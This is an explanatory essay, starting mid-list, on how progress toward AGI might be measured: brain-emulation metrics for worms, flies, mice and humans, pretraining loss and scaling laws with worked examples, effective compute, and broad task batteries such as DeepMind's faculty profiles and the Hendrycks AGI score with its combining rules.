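
- the volume of brain tissue they have scanned
- the resolution of the scans (they need a resolution of tens of nanometres to see individual synapses, the junctions between neurons)
- the number of neurons and synapses they have mapped, and the cost of each
- the share of neurons whose activity they can record at once, and how often they can sample it
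- the speed of a simulation, or simulated time divided by real time
- how well a model predicts recordings that researchers didn't use to build it
- how closely a simulated animal's behaviour matches a real one's

Volumes, neuron counts and speeds have true zeros and clear units, unlike most measures of intelligence. How well an emulation matches a brain's activity and behaviour is harder to score. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, write that the field has no standardised criteria for evaluating emulations.

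They distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly. But if a friend asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, the model would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

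Their figures show how far the work has come in four animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | The whole nervous system, several times | About half | Crawling and other basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | A female's brain; a male's brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models that predict feeding and grooming circuits |
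| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million in the cortex | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients | Human-scale tests with simplified neurons |

The human row shows how much the result depends on the measure. Simulations have approached the scale of the human brain, although researchers have mapped less than a millionth of one. These simulations test whether computers can handle the load and don't reproduce any real person's wiring. Even the number of neurons mapped is ambiguous, because the human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers had fully checked only 104.

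The definition of a whole brain has also changed. The 2025 report requires a model to include at least 90% of the neurons, while a later edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. No group has recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons by either standard, even in the worm.

The complete map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Cell* in September 2026, has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. More maps don't necessarily mean more accurate ones. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) finds that two reconstructions of the fly's compass circuit can differ about as much as two flies do, and that these differences break trained models of the circuit.

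### Counting neurons or judging behaviour

Suppose an examiner measures progress toward a human brain by the number of neurons mapped. A fly has about 0.00016% as many neurons as a human, so a complete fly map seems like almost no progress. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) presents the task as a series of multiplications: roughly 500 times more neurons from worm to fly, 500 from fly to mouse and 1,200 from mouse to human. On a logarithmic scale with the worm at 0 and the human at 1, the fly is at

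(log 140,000 − log 300) / (log 86,000,000,000 − log 300) ≈ 0.32.

The same map is 0.00016% of the way to a human brain on a linear scale and 32% on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic scale makes sense if multiplying the map's size by a given factor always takes about the same effort, but nobody knows whether it will.

Neither percentage depends on what the simulated animal can do. Three models show how different the result can be when behaviour counts:

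| Model | Neurons from the animal it imitates | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | About 300, the whole nervous system | Basic crawling |
| Eon Systems' fly | 139,255, the whole brain | Walks and grooms, but can't form memories |
| The "digital sphinx" | None | Walks very realistically as a fly |

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026), intended as a warning, connected the wiring diagram of a worm to a simulated fly body. Signals from the fly's senses went into the worm's neurons, and an artificial network trained by reinforcement learning turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The combination walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs.

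Judged by neuron count, Eon's fly would be complete and the sphinx would score zero, although the sphinx would score highly on a test of walking alone. The neuron count is the better guide here, because Brunton and colleagues designed the sphinx to be biologically meaningless, and the trained network could supply whatever the worm's wiring lacked. Similar problems appeared outside the laboratory after the male fly map came out, when people posted videos of virtual flies playing games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations he could check didn't include a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one music track and made little use of what it saw.

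OpenWorm shows the opposite problem, in which counting neurons overstates progress. By that count, the worm was finished when researchers published the first map of its nervous system in 1986. The OpenWorm project began in 2011, but its model still covers only a small part of what worms do. Living worms can find food by smell, learn to avoid harmful chemicals and sleep. One reason is that a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly or when neurons affect each other. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside the synapses.

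### Evidence that a copied part does its job

A test is more convincing when the modeller has less freedom to fit the result. For one model of the fly brain, researchers took the connection strengths from the map and fixed the other settings in advance. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions, according to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026).

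That paper extends the approach to a fly with a simulated body. The researchers wrote down the scoring criteria for 15 neural pathways before testing them. They also disabled and restored parts of the model to find which ones its behaviour depended on. When they replayed the fly's movements without sensory feedback, it reached only 2% of the sources it had been searching for, so the model was responding to its surroundings and not just moving in a useful pattern. They then added a rule that weakens certain connections when dopamine is present, and the fly learned to turn away from an odour. Eon's fly lacked the rules for changing connections that would let it learn, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

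If a model walks just as well after someone shuffles its connections, its walking is no evidence that the wiring map was right. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) uses this control, testing rewired networks alongside the real one. Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with a living animal's. At a conference in November 2026, a team presented a digital fly with each of 96 leg muscles linked to the neurons that control it. When the team prompted it to turn, the neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity like that of living flies, as 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*.

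These checks are stronger than most of those available for ACT-R or Soar because the model can be compared with a living animal. But they test how well the model copies a fly. Even a perfect copy would only be as intelligent as a fly, so the checks don't measure how close the model is to human intelligence.

### Whether a better copy is progress toward AGI

The best argument that copying simpler brains is progress toward AGI is that human brains are already generally intelligent, whereas nobody knows whether a finished ACT-R would be. If researchers could make a faithful working copy of a human brain, it should have human abilities. Each improvement in the methods for copying brains would then count as progress, even if the early copies were of worms and flies.

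One way to measure progress in brain mapping is the cost per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $100 billion, researchers would need to cut the cost to a little over $1 per neuron. This is a clear measure of progress in mapping, but researchers would still have to turn the map into a working model.

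The remaining distance also depends on which biological details matter. If wiring and simple model neurons are enough, most of the remaining work is scaling up. If researchers also have to measure hundreds of signalling chemicals or the behaviour of non-neuronal cells, they may be much further from the goal than the number of mapped neurons suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend finding out which details matter in small animals first. A fly model that failed without those chemicals would therefore be a useful result, even though it would add to the list of remaining work.

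Researchers could test whether better copies bring more general abilities by giving the simulated animals unfamiliar tasks. Suppose they built models of a fly and a mouse that both matched recorded brain activity well. They could test how well each model learned a new route to food, adapted when the route changed and applied what it had learned in a new setting. They could then give living flies and mice the same tests. If the mouse model learned more flexibly than the fly model, by about as much as real mice outdo real flies, the copying would have captured some of what makes one brain more general than another. If both models only reproduced familiar movements, the 500-fold increase in neurons from fly to mouse would have brought researchers closer to a complete map but not much closer to AGI.

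## What can be measured if AGI comes from scaling up neural networks?

Developers who expect AGI to come from larger neural networks have less choice about what to measure than brain emulation researchers do, because training already works by reducing one number, the network's error at prediction. They can track this error before a model can do anything useful. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI companies should use it to compare their models. He thinks the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from "training a compressor" on a huge amount of data. The Hutter Prize is based on the same theory, but it limits computing power.

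### Training loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gives the actual next token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The training loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

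| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average loss is 2.84. The perplexity is e raised to this power, or about 17. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. Some authors call the loss itself "log-perplexity".

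Developers usually report loss on text kept out of training, so a model gets no credit for memorising it. Unlike most AI test scores, loss has a true zero and a clear unit. It can also keep falling after a model has answered every question on a benchmark correctly. But even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because the same words can be followed by different ones.

The average also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If another model splits "chocolate" into two tokens, with losses of 3.60 and 0.31, the total for the sentence is the same, but the average falls from 2.84 to 2.13 because there are four tokens instead of three. Comparing the two models fairly requires dividing each total by a count that is the same for both, such as the number of characters.

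### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, based on work at OpenAI. They found that loss fell smoothly and predictably as they increased a model's parameters, its training data or the computing power (compute) used to train it. When they divided the compute well between size and data, loss was roughly proportional to

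C^(−0.05),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Ten times as much compute therefore reduced loss by about 11%, and halving it would have taken about a million times as much.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

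L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. For their data, E was 1.69, A was 406.4, B was 410.7, a was 0.34 and b was 0.28.

Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

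406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083,

410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163,

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. The two models took similar amounts of compute to train. Ranking them by parameter count would have put Gopher ahead, although Chinchilla did better on most tests.

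E describes how unpredictable the text is. There is no reason to think a system becomes an AGI when its loss reaches E, so the loss remaining above E doesn't measure how far a system is from AGI. E is also hard to estimate. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of DeepMind's data in 2024 and fitted the formula again, they got 1.82 for E.

Human performance at predicting the next token is no better as a goal. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at this task than even fairly small language models. If matching people at it were enough for AGI, AGI would have arrived several years ago.

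### From loss to ability

Loss is useful as a measure of progress toward AGI only if compute predicts loss and loss predicts what a model can do. There is good evidence that compute predicts loss as long as the training method stays the same. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes predicting the model's final loss from smaller models that each used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

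The evidence that loss predicts ability is also fairly strong, at least for averages. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 models on 12 benchmarks. The models that compressed text better had higher average scores, and the relationship was nearly linear. The same year, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on tasks, even if one was larger and the other had trained on more data.

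Both studies predate most of today's reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested the link on 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A straight-line formula using each model's loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in an index of capability. Measuring loss on code, web text or a miscellaneous set gave similar results. But the release date was important, because newer models scored higher than older ones with the same loss.

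Loss can't predict every ability, partly because it averages over so many tokens. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 tokens in a passage are answers to mathematical problems. If a model's loss on those 10 falls from 5 to 1, it has become much better at mathematics, but its average loss falls by only 0.004. A small improvement in predicting punctuation would lower the average by the same amount.

A high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak either. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, even though its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur in the text.

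### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could do almost no three-digit addition, while the larger ones could do some. If important abilities appear this way, they are hard to predict from a smooth fall in loss.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each with the same independent probability of being right, and gets credit only if all ten are right.

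| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 |

The model improves steadily, but its score stays close to zero for a long time and then rises fast. This resembles the earlier illustration of an AGI with ten interdependent parts, but here an examiner can see the hidden progress by scoring each token, without a theory of the model's parts. When Schaeffer and colleagues used scores that gave partial credit, many of the sudden jumps became gradual improvements.

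This doesn't settle the matter, because people often care whether the whole answer is right. A program with one wrong character may not run at all. Du and colleagues also found that, even with smoother scoring, models stayed at chance on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain level.

Researchers have had mixed results forecasting performance on particular tasks. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta's developers first predicted the probability the model would assign to the right answer, then converted this into accuracy. On a set of science questions, they only slightly underestimated their largest model's accuracy, even though the forecast extended over four orders of magnitude of compute. But when Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined published data on many tasks in 2025, performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases.

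The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's newest models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Loss may therefore track general improvement without predicting which capabilities will come next.

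Loss can also measure a simple kind of learning. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic compared models' loss on the 500th token of a passage with their loss on the 50th. A larger drop means the model made more use of the earlier text. This drop is close to the rate of improvement that Wang wants to measure. Large models had lower loss throughout, but the drop was about the same for models of very different sizes. By this measure, the larger models were more skilled but no better at learning from the passage. But the test covers only short stretches of text, so it may miss larger differences in how models learn unfamiliar tasks.

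### Effective compute and algorithmic efficiency

A scaling law describes one training method, and developers keep improving theirs. Effective compute adjusts for this. It is the amount of compute that a fixed older method would need to get the same result:

effective compute = actual compute × efficiency gain.

If a new method needs a quarter as much compute as the old one, a training run of 10^25 operations with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 operations.

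*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast this efficiency improves. Old and new models rarely take the same tests, and models soon get nearly everything right on the easier ones. The paper therefore uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both.

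Once models from different years are on one scale, researchers can estimate how much training compute it took to reach the same capability in each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that this amount falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after that.

The sixfold figure is less precise than it sounds, partly because it depends on which models researchers compare. If a company builds a capable model very inefficiently, the next model at that level will seem to show a huge gain, much of which makes up for the earlier waste. The scale also uses the scores of finished models, so the gain includes improvements in both pretraining and later training. And AI companies often don't disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it.

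Efficiency may not be a single number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help more in larger training runs. In his made-up example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tested it only on small models would conclude it hardly mattered.

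On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" allows for the largest models to have used more.

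These figures make compute a poor measure of how capable a model is. A model from 2026 may have been trained with no more compute than a much weaker model from 2024. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it to run experiments and produce training data. But he thinks loss is a much better indicator of a model's abilities than the size of its training run.

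### Reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools

Loss is an incomplete measure of progress because pretraining is no longer the only major source of it. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well. As Kaplan notes, the pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage.

OpenAI's models show how much difference it makes. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives the following figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

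| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model without the reasoning training of o1 and o3, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. o3's loss was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but it scored 22 points higher. Ranking the models by loss would therefore put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, even though o3 was considerably more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had the same loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

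Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in models that anyone can download. At a fixed loss, their capability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best such models improved overall. The 95% confidence interval for this fraction is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

Longer reasoning and better tools can also improve a model's results without changing its pretraining loss. A model can often solve a harder problem by writing out more steps, but OpenAI says this doesn't reduce its perplexity. The harness can matter just as much. Astra got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses, though its pretraining loss was the same.

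Epoch AI found that the best models' capability scores rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In nostalgebraist's Shortform, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer suspects that each company gets this kind of speed-up only once. The writer notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because each company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at that time. If so, a graph of pretraining loss would not show either acceleration.

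*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much. Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the test. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and critics have suggested that recent models may do well on it because their developers trained them on more code. Ivanov's results make this seem less likely, since he got much the same answer from loss on code as from loss on ordinary text.

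### Comparing companies by loss

Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This would require a measure that works across companies, and the published figures don't provide one. Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and Astra had a loss of 0.761, but their capability scores were 179.4 and 176.4, so they seem to be similar in ability. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that different tokens and test data give different losses. Although OpenAI and Anthropic both build large language models, they would need to agree on a common text and unit before they could compare losses.

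A shared test could fix this, but Kaplan thinks loss would still make a poor limit. Customers don't pay for low loss, so companies could let it rise without making their products worse, for instance by changing how they end pretraining. They could also keep a small pretrained model within the limit and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, along with measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

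Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. This is an advantage for a company tracking its own models over several years, but less of one for an outsider who wants to know which company is closest to AGI.

### Whether falling loss is progress toward AGI

The main objection is that a falling loss is progress toward AGI only if scaling leads to AGI. In Deutsch's comparison, lowering the loss would be like building a taller skyscraper, which brings no one closer to flight. Goertzel also doubts that language models are on the right path, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has long argued that predicting text won't teach a system to understand the physical world or plan in it. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, said in 2025 that language models imitate people and don't learn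 from the consequences of their own actions. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published that year, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

Models have improved considerably since that survey. Pachocki can point to a series of models whose loss fell as they became better at reasoning, programming and mathematics, and eventually proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that lower loss only improves imitation. It doesn't show that pretraining alone was enough, because the models that proved those results had also been trained extensively with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning partly answers Sutton's objection, because the model learns from whether its own attempts succeed.

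The strength of the evidence also depends on the definition of AGI. Broad improvement in useful tasks clearly counts as progress under OpenAI's definition, but falling loss is weaker evidence if an AGI must learn new skills as efficiently as a person. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. More data kept lowering the loss, but it also widened the gap between the amounts of data the model and the child needed.

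Even if scaling leads to AGI, loss doesn't measure how far away it is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but doesn't rise or fall in step with it. Equal drops in loss may therefore correspond to very different gains in capability.

OpenAI's forecast partly tests whether loss can measure progress. The company expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and one of its internal models had already reached 0.732 in November 2026. If loss keeps falling at the rate Cotra and Denain found, OpenAI will enter that range within about three months. If a model reached that range but could do little that Astra can't, that would be evidence against using loss to measure progress. A success would be harder to interpret, because "transformative" could describe almost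 any impressive result. The forecast would be a much better test if, before the model arrives, OpenAI named the abilities it expects.

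## What do broad task batteries measure?

Training loss can't rank a language model against Soar or a simulated fly, because it applies only to systems that predict text. Task batteries allow such comparisons by giving every system the same varied set of tests, but the results depend on which abilities the designers include and how they combine the scores.

### From levels to profiles

The levels of AGI that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 were an early step in this direction. In a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person and a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The next two levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The researchers also separated narrow systems from general ones, and classed AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts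 protein shapes, as superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at tasks such as mathematics, according to VentureBeat's *Here is how far we are to achieving AGI, according to DeepMind*.

These ratings depend heavily on who counts as skilled. A program that codes as well as the median professional programmer is better at coding than almost every adult, since most adults can't code.

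In March 2026 another DeepMind group proposed something closer to a psychological assessment. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

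A system takes a range of tests for each faculty. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education takes the same tests under the same conditions, and the examiner works out what share of them the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. If a system outperformed 95% of people at reasoning and 15% at learning, averaging the two to 55% would make it look fairly ordinary and hide the gap between them.

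Percentiles aren't equal steps, though. If people's scores follow a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about the same increase in score as moving from the 98th to the 99th.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the human sample. Most adults would not meet this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would be. A system that falls slightly below the median on one faculty therefore isn't necessarily less general than a person.

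The framework is a plan for a battery that is not yet finished. The paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems and reports large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Judging what a system does

Like the 2023 levels, the framework covers what a system accomplishes, not how it does it. For example, psychologists usually divide human memory into short-term and long-term stores, but Burnell and colleagues regard these as mechanisms of the brain that may not be relevant to AI. They would measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

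Burnell and colleagues also think that some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines. Their list of faculties includes forgetting, which helps people store and retrieve information efficiently, but a machine with vast storage might lose little by being bad at it. Machines also have abilities that people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lasers, and these don't fit naturally into the list. A low score could therefore mean that a machine has a serious weakness or that it is bad at something it doesn't need. They acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

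Ignoring the mechanism also makes it hard to decide what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the model together with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and nobody uses the model alone. They admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. As a partial solution, they would give the human participants the same tools.

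### How the AGI score works

The AGI score in *A Definition of AGI* is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a theory of human abilities that draws on more than a century of research into which test scores rise and fall together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of ten percentage points.

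| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's score is divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people know, one for planning and one for adaptation. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a hidden rule, learn only whether each choice was right, and have to notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

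For long-term memory storage, a system might have to recall an address from earlier in the day or apply a formatting rule that someone explained earlier in the week. Neither model earned any points for this. Retrieval gives up to six points for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and up to four for not making things up. Both models got four for fluency and none for not making things up. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 gave made-up answers to more than 30% of the questions on one test of factual recall. Khoja also co-authored the AGI score.

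A model can improve considerably without raising its score, partly because scores come in whole points. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%, yet GPT-5 received neither of the two points for visual reasoning. Scores are also capped, so a model that knows far more than any person can't get more than ten points for knowledge. The cap makes sense for a measure of distance from human level.

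The total also depends on what the list includes. At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from tasks involving images or sound. Without vision and hearing, the average of the other eight abilities is 34% for GPT-4 and 59% for GPT-5, a gain of 25 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples but don't supply a fixed test, so anyone can grade a new model using the best tests available. This makes the definition less likely to become obsolete, but two graders may reach different totals. The *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so its latest score is for a model released a year earlier. In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

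### Test contamination

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the answers. This problem, called contamination, affects any battery that uses published questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem substantially changed models' results.

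Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this kind of change as a check. If a model scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on new ones of equal difficulty, the difference suggests that it memorised some answers or learned tricks that work only on the originals. Burnell and colleagues would keep the questions private and have an independent group audit the results.

Keeping the questions private doesn't stop developers from practising the format, as they could with ARC-AGI-3. Selective reporting is another problem, and Kearns says it has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of chatbots. A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result will look better than one that tests a single version, even if nobody has seen the questions.

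### How the combining rule changes the answer

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its average is 81%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, is zero. Of the two, only the average lets strong abilities make up for a missing one.

*A Definition of AGI* uses the plain average of its ten scores but warns that it could mislead. A system could have an AGI score of 90% and still have a form of amnesia because it has no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the ten scores along with the AGI score.

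*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses a formula called a power mean, which covers both rules:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the plain average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. The paper's final measure is the average of AGI(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

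| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The 58% is from an earlier version of GPT-5's AGI score. The 16% is GPT-5's geometric mean, which should be zero because the model scored zero for memory storage. The paper avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth of full marks. If the replacement were a million times smaller, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 4%. The 16% therefore depends on an arbitrary choice and doesn't measure anything about GPT-5.

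The paper also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. The plain average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. A developer could therefore raise the plain average by improving almost any ability, but the obvious way to raise the geometric mean would be to improve memory.

Scores under stricter rules also depend on how finely the examiner divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing because it transcribes speech well and has a fairly good voice, but it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing speech sounds. If the examiner applies the geometric mean to these smaller abilities, the 60% falls almost to zero. On a detailed enough list, almost any system would probably score zero somewhere, and perhaps most people would too.

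The paper supports its final measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions scored 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because solving all the puzzles is not the same as reaching AGI. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 85% on the same puzzles, and few people would conclude that it was 85% of the way to AGI.

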